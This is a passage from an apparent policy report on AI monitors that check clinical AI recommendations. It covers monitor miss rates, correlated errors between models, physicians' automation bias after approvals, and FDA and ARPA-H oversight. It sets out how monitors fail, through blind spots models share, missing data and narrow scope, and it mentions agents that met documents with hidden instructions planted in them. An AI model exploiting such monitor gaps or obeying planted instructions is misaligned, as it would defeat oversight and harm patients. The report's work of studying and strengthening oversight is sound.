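If most of a recommender's severe errors are omissions, as in the NOHARM result, a monitor that misses omissions gives the least protection against the most common kind of severe error. The running case has two omissions: nobody ordered a potassium test, and the proposal didn't warn about the combination. The monitor's written reasons probably wouldn't have alerted the physician either. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) examined medical chatbot answers that AI judges had called complete and clinicians had called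 incomplete. In 49% to 77% of these disagreements, the judge's explanation did not mention the missing item.

A monitor also misses errors because it does not receive the information that would expose them. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in 416 records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital record system, then had six AI judges assess the faulty and correct versions separately. When the judges saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct versions and could not pick out errors that left the answer unchanged. The simulation's own grading software passed all 38 cases in which the agent had ordered something without first looking up the required laboratory result.

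The judges did much better when they could see each step the agent took and what the record system returned, and false alarms fell to between 6% and 8%. Together with a rule-based checker that had the full patient record, they caught 97% of the planted errors, but as with ClinGuard, these were mostly of kinds that such rules anticipate. Seeing the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it made the judges worse at catching misreported values, perhaps because a fluent explanation makes a wrong number look right. MedGemma, a judge with medical training, did worse than the general model of the same size and was the only judge to miss dangerous overdoses.

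This makes the data feed, which the hospital controlled, especially important in the running case. A monitor that received only the antibiotic proposal and a one-line summary could hardly have detected the danger.

Sometimes the information is present and looks right but is wrong. In the Charité simulation, the agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the episodes that contained one, whether or not an error followed, and 58% of the high-severity false statements they wrote cited it as their source. An honest mistake in a referral letter seems harder to catch than an attack. With both safeguards running, 17.4% of the misleading variants still ended in a high-severity error, whereas the same AI checker had stopped 24 of 25 scripted attacks in which a document contained hidden instructions to the agent.

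Rules have the same problem, since they can confirm that a source exists and is current, but not that it is correct or supports the conclusion.

Monitors also miss harmful recommendations that fall outside what they check. Suppose, again as an illustration, that only 10 of the 50 harmful recommendations breach an ethical criterion and that an ethics monitor catches 9 of them. Its maker can report a miss rate of 10%, but the monitor approves 41 of the 50 harmful recommendations, or 82%. MedGuard's score of 94.6 for ethics is good, but it has no bearing on whether an ethics-only check would have saved the woman.

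Finally, a monitor may know less than the system it checks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used language models to grade other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. A grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer itself, and it marked down correct answers that it did not know. A monitor that is weaker than the recommender can therefore block good advice and approve errors they both make.

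### Whether another model helps

The evidence suggests that buying the monitor from a different company, as the hospital in the running case did, is a less effective precaution than one would hope.

Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so the best products on the market may be the most likely to make the same mistakes.

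Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models acting as judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, each chose the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time. But they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. To express what this costs, the researchers use an effective number of judges:

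effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. The three leading models count as about 1.4 independent judges. Another panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five smaller open models two sets of instructions. Its correlation was 0.21, so it counts as about 3.5 independent judges. The formula measures how much separate evidence the votes contain, but it does not predict how often the majority will be right.

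The same correlation can be used to estimate how many harmful approvals would remain after adding a second monitor. If both monitors have miss rate m and their errors have correlation ρ, the second will miss a fraction m + ρ(1 − m) of what the first missed. With a miss rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.56, that fraction is 65%, so 6 or 7 of the 10 harmful approvals would remain, instead of 2 if the errors were independent. This is only a rough estimate, because Hossain and colleagues measured errors of every kind on general questions, and the correlation for missed clinical harm could be higher or lower.

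Pairing a leading model with a smaller open one reduced the correlation to 0.07. If such a monitor also missed 20%, between 2 and 3 harmful approvals would remain. But the open models chose correctly only about two-thirds of the time, so a hospital would get a more independent but less accurate monitor.

Medical AI systems can also fail on the same cases. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven systems 32 difficult real cases, and all seven failed on 11 of them. On one hip X-ray, they all missed the same second fracture. Pairs of systems agreed on 74.4% of pass-or-fail verdicts, modestly more than the 66.8% expected by chance. The excess matters because the shared failures fall on hard cases, where a second opinion is most valuable. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested four groups of three models and found that many of their high-risk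 errors were unanimous.

The reason the errors coincide is less clear. Shared training data is often blamed, and some cases are hard for everyone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster type of AI judge and found that both were wrong in the same places. It lists possible reasons, including overlapping training, over-literal reading of the criteria and disagreement among the human graders who supplied the correct answers, but its data cannot show which ones apply. If human labels are part of the problem, changing vendors will not remove it.

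There is also evidence that deliberation among models can reduce harmful answers. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) formed councils of four models to work on 100 invented eye cases. Each model answered alone, all four ranked the anonymous answers, and one of them wrote a final version. For the leading commercial models, 10.0% of the council's answers were potentially harmful, compared with 22.5% for the members working alone. Councils of cheaper commercial models and of open models improved too. However, the study compared the councils with their members' average, not with the best member, and used another language model to judge which answers were harmful. If that model missed the same harms as the councils, the true harm rates would be higher.

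In the NOHARM study, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues also tested teams, in which models reviewed their own plans, revised another model's plan or merged several plans into one. Some teams reduced harm and others did not, and the gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer. Reviewing another model's work raised the benchmark's overall score by 2.6 percentage points compared with reviewing one's own, so the models' errors were at least partly different, but the choice of final reviewer mattered more.

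That seems to conflict with the Charité result, where a stronger checker made no difference, but the tasks were different. A reviewer in a NOHARM team could use its medical knowledge to rewrite the plan and add whatever was missing. The Charité checker could only pass an entry or send it back, and many of the remaining errors were based on documents that looked sound to both models. A hospital whose monitor only approves or blocks should not expect the improvements that councils and rewriting teams achieved.

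### From simulation to live care

None of these studies gives the miss rate of a monitor in routine use. Researchers usually plant one known error at a time, but a real recommendation can have several faults that interact. Test sets often contain as many unsafe answers as safe ones, so a larger share of alarms is correct than would be on a ward where harmful advice is rare. Researchers also judge potential harm from text. Eminovic and colleagues say that their error rates do not estimate those of routine practice. Simulations leave out staff who grow tired of false alarms and suppliers who update a model after the hospital has tested it.

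A trial planned at Duke would provide some of the missing evidence on ClinGuard. Clinicians would label the faults that occur naturally during its silent trial run, and hospital units would then start using it at randomly chosen times.

A hospital can also measure how much its own monitor misses, but it has to review what the monitor approved as well as what it flagged. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a workable method for a system that checks claims against heart-disease guidelines. A stronger model re-examined 300 claims that the checker had accepted and disagreed with the checker on 11. A clinician then reviewed those 11 and a random 89 of the others, without seeing either model's verdict.

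The random part is essential because errors that both models miss appear nowhere else. It also has to be large. In the illustrative example, where the monitor misses one harmful recommendation in five, a random sample of 100 approvals would contain about one harmful recommendation on average, and nearly a third of such samples would contain none. A hospital that checked 100 approvals and found nothing wrong would therefore have learned little about how often its monitor misses harmful recommendations.

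## Whether a monitor's approval makes the next checker less careful

A hospital cannot work out how much harmful advice reaches patients from its monitor's miss rate alone, because the amount also depends on what the physician does after an approval. A physician who believes another system has already checked a prescription may check it less carefully, skipping the medication list or skimming the laboratory results. The two checks together can then catch less than their separate catch rates would imply. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking "automation bias".

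Checking less carefully after a monitor's approval can be sensible. Approval from a decent monitor is evidence that the advice is sound, and a physician with little time should spend it where errors are more likely. But the physician may become less careful than the monitor's performance warrants, or stop checking something the monitor never checked.

### When the monitor still helps

The illustrative recommender from the previous section issues 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are harmful, and its monitor misses 20% of those. Suppose the physician catches 60% of harmful recommendations when there is no monitor, but only 30% after seeing an approval. Without the monitor, 20 harmful recommendations reach patients. With it, the monitor approves 10, the physician catches 3 of them, and 7 reach patients. If the physician had stayed as careful as before, only 4 would have. The physician's reduced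 care therefore lets 3 more harmful recommendations through, but 13 fewer reach patients than without the monitor.

In general, if c is the physician's catch rate without a monitor, a is the catch rate after an approval, and m is the monitor's miss rate, then:

share of harmful advice reaching patients without the monitor = 1 − c

share reaching patients with the monitor = m(1 − a)

The monitor stops helping when the two are equal, which happens at a miss rate of m = (1 − c) / (1 − a). Here that is 0.4 / 0.7, or about 57%.

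Even if the physician signed every recommendation the monitor approved without reading it, the monitor would reduce harm as long as it missed less than the 40% of harmful recommendations that the physician misses alone. A less careful physician is therefore a serious threat mainly when the monitor is weak or its scope is narrow. The ethics-only monitor in the previous section approved 41 of the 50 harmful recommendations, a miss rate of 82%. The table shows how many of the 50 would reach patients, compared with 20 without a monitor.

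| Monitor | Physician still catches 60% | Physician catches 30% | Physician stops checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 20% | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Ethics only, misses 82% | 16 | 29 | 41 |

A hospital that bought the ethics-only monitor would do slightly better than before if its physicians ignored the approvals, but considerably worse if the approvals reassured them.

These figures assume that nobody overrides the monitor when it correctly blocks a recommendation. They also do not show why the physician's catch rate falls. The errors that a monitor misses are probably harder to spot than average, so a physician might catch fewer of them even when checking just as carefully. Hiding the monitor's approval from the physician would restore lost effort but would not make those errors easier to spot.

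### Prescribing with a checker that stays silent

The closest clinical experiment to a false approval predates language models. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each scenario included one drug that was clearly unsafe for the patient. In three scenarios the software had no checker, in three it gave a correct alert for the unsafe drug, and in three it gave no alert for the unsafe drug and a false alert for a safe one.

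Students missed 49.1% of the unsafe drugs with no checker, 8.3% with a correct alert, and 77.8% when the checker failed to flag them. The researchers assigned scenarios to conditions at random, so harder errors cannot explain the difference. The students had a drug reference on the same screens and were told in their instructions that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always look the drugs up. Interruptions and longer patient histories made no significant difference.

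These results give a break-even point based on behaviour instead of invented catch rates. An imperfect checker would leave students worse off than no checker if it missed more than about 59% of unsafe drugs, close to the 57% in the illustration. If it missed 20%, about 22% of the unsafe drugs would get through, less than half the rate without a checker.

Students also withheld a safe drug in 64.3% of the scenarios with a false alarm, compared with 7.4% when there was no checker. The illustrative monitor blocks 95 sound recommendations, so if physicians deferred to it as often as the students did, about 61 patients would go without a treatment they should have had.

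The silent failures and the false alarms always occurred together, so the false alarm may have drawn attention away from the real error. The participants were students, and few had any training in electronic prescribing. A checker's silence is also weaker reassurance than an explicit approval with written reasons, so a monitor's approval could have a larger effect.

### Physicians who receive wrong AI advice

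More recent experiments involve practising physicians, but they test bad advice from one system, with no monitor. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial run in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which for half the physicians contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The score covers all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

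Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of each gap exists because correct suggestions helped the readers, so the gaps are larger than the harm wrong suggestions did compared with working alone.

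Physicians seem least careful with advice when something else appears to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources. They judged whether the sources supported the answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they saw no support for the AI's answer in the citations, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a citation supported it.

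The researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random, so this is an association and may not be causal. Difficult questions may both lead to plausible citations and leave physicians unsure. Trusting the citations was also reasonable on average, since the AI was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 66% of the others. An approval might similarly make physicians quicker to accept good advice and slower to reject bad advice. But a physician can open and read a cited article, whereas an approval may come with only a sentence or two of reasons.

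Published rates of automation bias vary widely, partly because researchers divide by different totals. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, but that total includes every assessment in which the AI gave good advice. By the same method, the physicians in the dermatology study gave in to wrong advice in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2%. The rate rises to 35% if we count only the decisions where they were right and the AI was wrong. The 35% rate is the relevant one when a monitor has just approved a harmful recommendation. Time pressure did not make the tissue experts give in more often, but it made their errors larger.

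### Double checks by nurses and pilots

Hospitals have long relied on double checks for medication. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses almost always complied, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning that the nurse who prepared the dose shared information that could influence the colleague checking it.

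Double-checking had no significant association with errors when the rules required it (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). When it was optional and nurses chose to do it, errors were less likely (odds ratio 0.71). Nurses may pay more attention to checks they choose to make, but careful nurses may also choose to check more often, and an observational study cannot separate these explanations. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average.

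The physician in the running case also makes a primed check, because the physician sees the antibiotic and the approval on the screen before forming a view.

Checkers can also miss an error when they pay close attention to the right step. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, observers recorded 29 errors that a double check could still have stopped, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses checked the faulty step but did not notice the error. A record that a check took place is therefore weak evidence of its quality, as *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* also points out.

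Experts still disagree about whether double-checking works when people do it properly. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that it works better than a single check. Most of the comparative studies had not established whether the checks were independent, so they could not show how well independent checks work. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, agrees that good studies are lacking but defends independent checks when hospitals use them selectively.

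Aviation researchers studied the same problem with automated aids. Aviation Today (2000) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues put 80 students in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. The students with the aid had a much lower response rate than those who had only the flight instruments.

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether adding a second person would reduce automation bias. Two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss a problem that the automation had not flagged, and just as likely to follow a wrong instruction that other readings contradicted. Training about automation bias reduced the wrongly followed instructions but not the missed problems. These results are discouraging for the running case, in which the physician and the pharmacist both had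 to notice a danger that nothing on the screen indicated.

Reminding people of their responsibility may not help much. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots trained on computerized displays fly simulated scenarios, and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though they may just have been more careful to begin with. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. A physician could likewise sincerely but wrongly remember looking at the potassium result.

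### Sagan's argument about redundancy

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a more general case that extra protection can reduce safety. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* responded to calls for more guards at US nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Sagan described three ways in which extra guards could backfire, and each has a counterpart in a hospital:

- **Common-mode error.** One fault defeats several protections together. If the data feed drops the medication list, the recommender, the monitor and the physician's screen may all be missing the spironolactone.
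- **Social shirking.** Each guard relies on the others and does less. This is the physician who catches 30% instead of 60%.
- **Overcompensation.** People who feel better protected take more risks. Hospital managers might switch off the conventional interaction alerts because they have bought a monitor, or give each physician twice as many recommendations to sign.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tests these ideas with a computer simulation of a generic security system. In the simulation, common-mode errors made the system less secure as the number of guards grew. Shirking made the extra guards inefficient and worsened the effect of common-mode errors. Overcompensation did not backfire by itself, but it made the system more vulnerable to common-mode errors.

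The simulation matches the arithmetic for a monitor that misses 20%, where lost effort reduces the benefit without eliminating it. Its result for the ethics-only monitor is too favorable, since lost effort alone is enough to make that monitor do net harm. Sagan identifies ways an added check can fail, but whether a particular hospital's monitor does more harm than good depends on its miss rate and on how physicians respond to it.

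### Evidence that physicians do not simply defer

Clinicians also ignore good advice. In the NOHARM study, Wu and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 101 US physicians in general practice, internal medicine and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote management plans for two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but these plans still scored below those of many AI systems working alone.

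The chat records help explain why. Physicians who used the AI sent it fewer than two messages per case on average, and they often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and the AI as they had used it.

Limited attention could explain both this result and the findings on automation bias, although the two seem to conflict. In the NOHARM trial, physicians had to write the plan, so including a suggestion took extra work. In the running case, the order is already on the screen, and signing it is easier than questioning it. To save time, a busy physician could leave out a useful suggestion to repeat a potassium test in the first setting and sign a harmful prescription in the second. If limited attention is the cause, the design of the screen matters at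 least as much as the physician's general attitude to AI.

A trial in real clinics also found little sign of deference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians whose patients had used a chatbot before the visit with notes by physicians whose patients had not. It found no significant difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment, and a classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes. This is good evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but weaker evidence about whether they would have caught a rare harmful recommendation.

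### How overseeing physicians performed in Google's study

Vedadi and colleagues recruited 20 experienced primary care physicians to review notes and draft patient messages written by g-AMIE, Google's system for interviewing patients. The physicians did not know whether an AI or a human clinician had conducted each interview, and they were told to act as if they would be responsible for the outcome. They accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of the 60 scenarios.

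That acceptance rate does not prove that the physicians were careless. They accepted messages from nurse practitioners and physician assistants at the same rate, and the AI's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios. They also read what they signed. They thought about 40% of the sections needed clinically significant edits, and the researchers found in a qualitative review that the physicians consistently corrected details the AI had made up.

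Independent physicians compared the AI's diagnoses before and after the reviewing physicians edited them. They judged that the edits improved the diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Overall, they found no significant improvement in the quality of care. Review took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, but the reviewing physicians found it mentally demanding.

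The diagnoses left little room for improvement, and the raters may have misjudged edits that mainly shortened long notes. The physicians also said the software gave them too few ways to contact the patient or escalate care. The study shows that experienced physicians can work hard at a review without making the result measurably safer. Because every case reached them with a diagnosis proposed by the AI or a human clinician, the study cannot show whether reading a proposed diagnosis reduced their effort.

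### The missing experiment

No published trial appears to have shown clinicians a second AI's approval and measured how carefully they then checked the advice. In the nearest experiment, reported in *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked 516 online workers to judge, with an AI's help, whether film reviews were positive or negative. Some also saw an opinion that they believed came from a different AI but that other workers had supplied.

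People were not more likely to follow a wrong recommendation when the second opinion agreed with it. In some comparisons they were slightly less likely to, perhaps because another opinion prompted them to think again. Disagreement usually reduced their reliance on the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. However, over-reliance fell significantly in every group shown a second opinion except one. That group saw opinions labelled as AI that usually agreed with the original AI, which is the arrangement most like a monitor that approves nearly everything. Anyone can judge a film review by reading it, and a wrong answer harms nobody, so these results may not apply to a physician with forty prescriptions to sign.

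Another experiment with the public, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested an AI's verdicts on political headlines. The AI identified 90% of the false headlines, but seeing its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true from false. When its verdict on a false headline was "uncertain", people believed the headline more. A hospital should therefore test how physicians interpret an "uncertain" verdict before relying on it as a warning.

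A clinical trial would give physicians the same recommendations, some of them harmful, and randomly vary what they were told about the monitor. One group would see no verdict, another a plain approval, and a third an approval that listed what the monitor had not checked. A fourth group could record a decision before seeing the approval. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial in which AI advice improved diagnosis both as a first and as a second opinion, so asking physicians to decide first need not remove the benefit.

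The main outcome would be the share of wrongly approved recommendations that physicians caught. The researchers would also need to record how many sound recommendations physicians rejected, whether physicians opened the medication list and laboratory results, and for how long. Comparing identical recommendations with and without an approval would show whether physicians missed errors because the approval made them check less carefully or because the errors were hard to spot.

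Such a trial would have to be large if errors were as rare as in the illustration. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 30% would take roughly 42 harmful approvals in each group, before allowing for differences between physicians. If 1.2% of approvals are harmful, each group would need about 3,600 approved recommendations. Researchers could plant errors more often to save time, but physicians who kept finding errors would probably stay more alert than usual.

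## How the United States regulates monitors of clinical AI

A company may be able to sell a monitor in the United States without running such a trial. The FDA can demand evidence of a monitor's safety only if the monitor is a medical device, and some monitors probably are not.

Device status also affects reporting and lawsuits after a patient dies. If a device may have caused or contributed to the death, the hospital must report the death to the FDA and the device's maker within ten working days. It has no such duty for software that is not a device. FDA approval can also bar some lawsuits by the family against a device's maker.

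### The four criteria

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. This guidance is not binding, so a maker may take another approach that satisfies the Act.

The middle column of the table summarizes the FDA's text. The last column is a reading of that text, not the agency's position.

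| Criterion | What the FDA says | The monitor in the running case (a reading) |
|---|---|---|
| The software does not process medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns from sensors | A potassium result in the record is acceptable. Software that works out the potassium level from the test's raw signal is a device | Met, if the monitor uses only the record |
| It displays, analyzes or prints medical information | This covers what clinicians might discuss about a patient, along with guidelines and published studies | Met for her record, uncertain for the recommender's draft |
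| It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional | Lists of options qualify. A specific treatment output or directive does not | Doubtful, because "approved" is a verdict on one treatment |
| It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them | The professional should learn what data the software used, how it works, how well it did in testing and what was missing | Probably not met if the screen shows only "approved" |

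A monitor that checks only consent and confidentiality might not need this exemption, because its maker can argue that it has no diagnostic or treatment purpose and is therefore not a device. That argument is weaker for a monitor that also checks for bodily harm.

The regulatory status of conventional drug-interaction software is much clearer. The FDA lists drug-interaction warnings among its examples of software that is not a device, provided a clinician can review their basis. Another example is software that flags low potassium when a physician orders digoxin, a heart drug. A warning about trimethoprim and spironolactone would be almost the same kind of product, so this simple check, which could have saved the patient, would probably not have needed FDA review.

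### What changed in January 2026

The FDA published an earlier version of the guidance in 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that it added conditions the Act does not contain. The agency replaced it on January 6, 2026, and reissued the new text with a small correction on January 29. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the changes as incremental, but one of them is directly relevant to the running case.

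The FDA still holds that software giving a specific treatment output fails the criterion on recommendations. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, the agency now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, which means the software remains a device but the FDA does not plan to enforce the device requirements against it. The FDA could reverse this policy without a change in the law.

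One of the agency's examples is software that uses a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics to recommend a specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider. The recommender in the running case does nearly the same thing.

Whether the policy covers that recommender depends on how one reads "only one option is clinically appropriate". A strict reading excludes it, because trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole was dangerous for this woman and other antibiotics exist. On a looser reading, the FDA means a type of product, and the policy applies even when the product recommends a bad option for a particular patient. The antibiotic example seems to favour the looser reading, since most infections respond to more than one drug. The FDA does not say who decides whether only one option is appropriate, or when.

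In 2022 the FDA considered whether a decision was time-critical under its criterion on recommendations, as National Law Review's *FDA Issues Final Guidance* notes. It now considers urgency only when deciding whether a clinician can review the basis of the advice. The FDA reasons that automation bias gets worse when a clinician has too little time to consider other information, so software for urgent decisions does not qualify for the exemption.

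A urinary infection is rarely that urgent. The physician in the running case might still have had only seconds for each signature, but that would be because of the hospital's staffing. The Act's test depends on what the maker intended the software to do, and the FDA's examples describe clinicians whom the maker expects to have enough time. A product could therefore pass the test and still be used in a hospital where nobody has time to review its output.

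### Whether a physician can review an approval

The FDA recommends that software makers identify the intended users and patients, list the data the software needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data. Makers may use other methods if a clinician can still independently review the basis for the software's recommendations.

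A monitor that shows only "approved" falls well short of this standard. The closest example in the guidance is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its maker discloses the purpose, the intended patients and a training set of 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the decision is not urgent. The FDA still classifies it as a device because the clinician cannot see which data the software used, how the training cases were distributed or which variables drove the result. By analogy, a monitor that shows only its verdict is a device unless its labelling or another screen supplies the missing information. Enforcement discretion would not cover it either, since that policy applies only to software that meets the other criteria.

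The monitor's maker could reasonably reply that the physician could review the antibiotic recommendation itself, using the drug list and the laboratory results, and that the monitor made no recommendation of its own. But a separate criterion for the exemption requires the monitor to support or provide a recommendation. If its approval does neither, the monitor cannot use the exemption, and if the approval does support the recommendation, the physician needs to know the basis for that support.

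Following the FDA's advice might have helped the patient. A screen that read "spironolactone: on drug list; last potassium test: four months ago" would have given the physician the two most important facts. A written reason like MedGuard's would help, but the physician would also need to know how the monitor had performed on similar patients.

### Three ways to supply the monitor

If the monitor is part of the recommender, the FDA looks at each function of the product separately. Some functions may be devices and others not. When the agency reviews a device function, the law lets it consider how the other functions affect safety. If the recommender is a device and its maker presents the built-in monitor as a safeguard, the FDA could reasonably ask how often the monitor misses harmful advice.

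Whether the FDA reviews a monitor depends largely on who receives the software's advice. The FDA states that software is a device if it makes recommendations to patients or caregivers instead of professionals. The agency is therefore likely to consider a monitor inside a patient-facing agent during a review, but it might never see the same monitor inside a tool for physicians.

In the running case, the monitor comes from a separate company, and each product has its own intended use. The FDA might not enforce its rules against the recommender, because of the antibiotic example. It probably would enforce them against the monitor if the monitor shows only a verdict. Neither company sells the combination, so neither is clearly required to show the FDA how the two products perform together.

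The FDA's guidance doesn't settle whether the draft a separate monitor receives counts as medical information. The FDA accepts one product's output as medical information for another in some circumstances, and gives the example of a summary of marks made by legally marketed image-reading software. But the monitor's draft comes from a recommender that may never have gone through FDA review.

The hospital could also build its own monitor. The four criteria depend on what the software does, and the guidance contains no exception for hospitals. Federal law does excuse licensed practitioners from registering as device makers if they make a device solely for use in their own practice, but it is unclear whether a large hospital system would qualify. In practice, the FDA may never learn about software that nobody markets. A hospital that built its own monitor could measure the miss rate directly,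 and it could not blame a vendor for withholding it.

### FDA documents on AI that checks AI

The decision-support guidance has no example of software that approves or blocks another AI system's recommendations. A more recent FDA discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, comes closer to giving one. The FDA published it on August 18, 2026, and states that it is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

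The paper contains 26 questions, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026). The paper proposes rating risk by the consequences of a wrong output and by how much the software does on its own. The levels of activity, from lowest to highest, are giving information, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and full autonomy. Judging by these labels, adding an AI supervisor would probably not move an agent out of the fully autonomous level, because the level below it requires a human professional. The FDA may take a different view.

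Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA also asks whether AI agents need extra evaluation or oversight because they act in several steps, use outside tools and leave fewer opportunities for human review. An AI supervisor could be one form of oversight. But neither Lenz nor Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions any proposal for how to test such a supervisor or who would be responsible for its errors.

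In the paper, the FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This monitoring could include repeated benchmark tests and having clinicians review samples of the output. Lenz observes that the agency has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

Many recommenders and monitors will run on a general-purpose model from a third company. The FDA is considering letting that company file confidential information about its model for device makers to cite. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a filing would not authorize the model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to demonstrate safety themselves. The model's developer would not take over that duty, even if the recommender and the monitor failed together because they used the same model.

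New rules may take a long time. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later. The new paper has drawn more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Hospitals that already use generative systems for clinical advice are therefore relying on exemptions, enforcement discretion or the absence of any challenge.

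### ADVOCATE's supervisory agent

ADVOCATE, ARPA-H's heart-failure programme, is the US government's most detailed plan for AI that supervises AI. It has a budget of $62.7 million over four years. ARPA-H funds research and does not regulate.

The programme's manager, the cardiologist Haider Warraich, told Fierce Healthcare in *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* that the FDA cannot authorize an "AI doctor" but can authorize a technology that improves outcomes for heart-failure patients. ARPA-H chose a high-risk use so that the product would clearly fall under the FDA's authority and set a precedent. Warraich expects the supervisor to be the harder part to build.

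According to ARPA-H, Stanford University's supervisor will filter for outliers, then screen outputs against rules, then audit them with a "deep-research" agent. Each stage will use more computing power than the last, and the system will give a reason for each claim that people can inspect. This is a sensible way to limit computing, but it could miss errors that look routine. If only suspicious outputs reached the audit, a prescription like the one in the running case might never be audited, because a common antibiotic for a common infection is not an outlier.

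Speed is another constraint. The ARPA-H bidding document sets a target response time for the supervisor of under one second by the end of the second year. If that limit also applies to the auditing agent, the audit must be brief. Otherwise, some actions will have to wait for the audit or go ahead before it finishes.

ARPA-H sets numerical targets for both systems but no target for the share of harmful actions that the supervisor approves:

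| What ARPA-H measures | Target in year one | Target in year two |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-facing agent: serious errors | Under 5% | Under 3% |
| Patient-facing agent: appropriate actions | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Supervisor: judging the agent's accuracy | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Supervisor: judging urgency and the risk of intervening | Over 90% | Over 97% |

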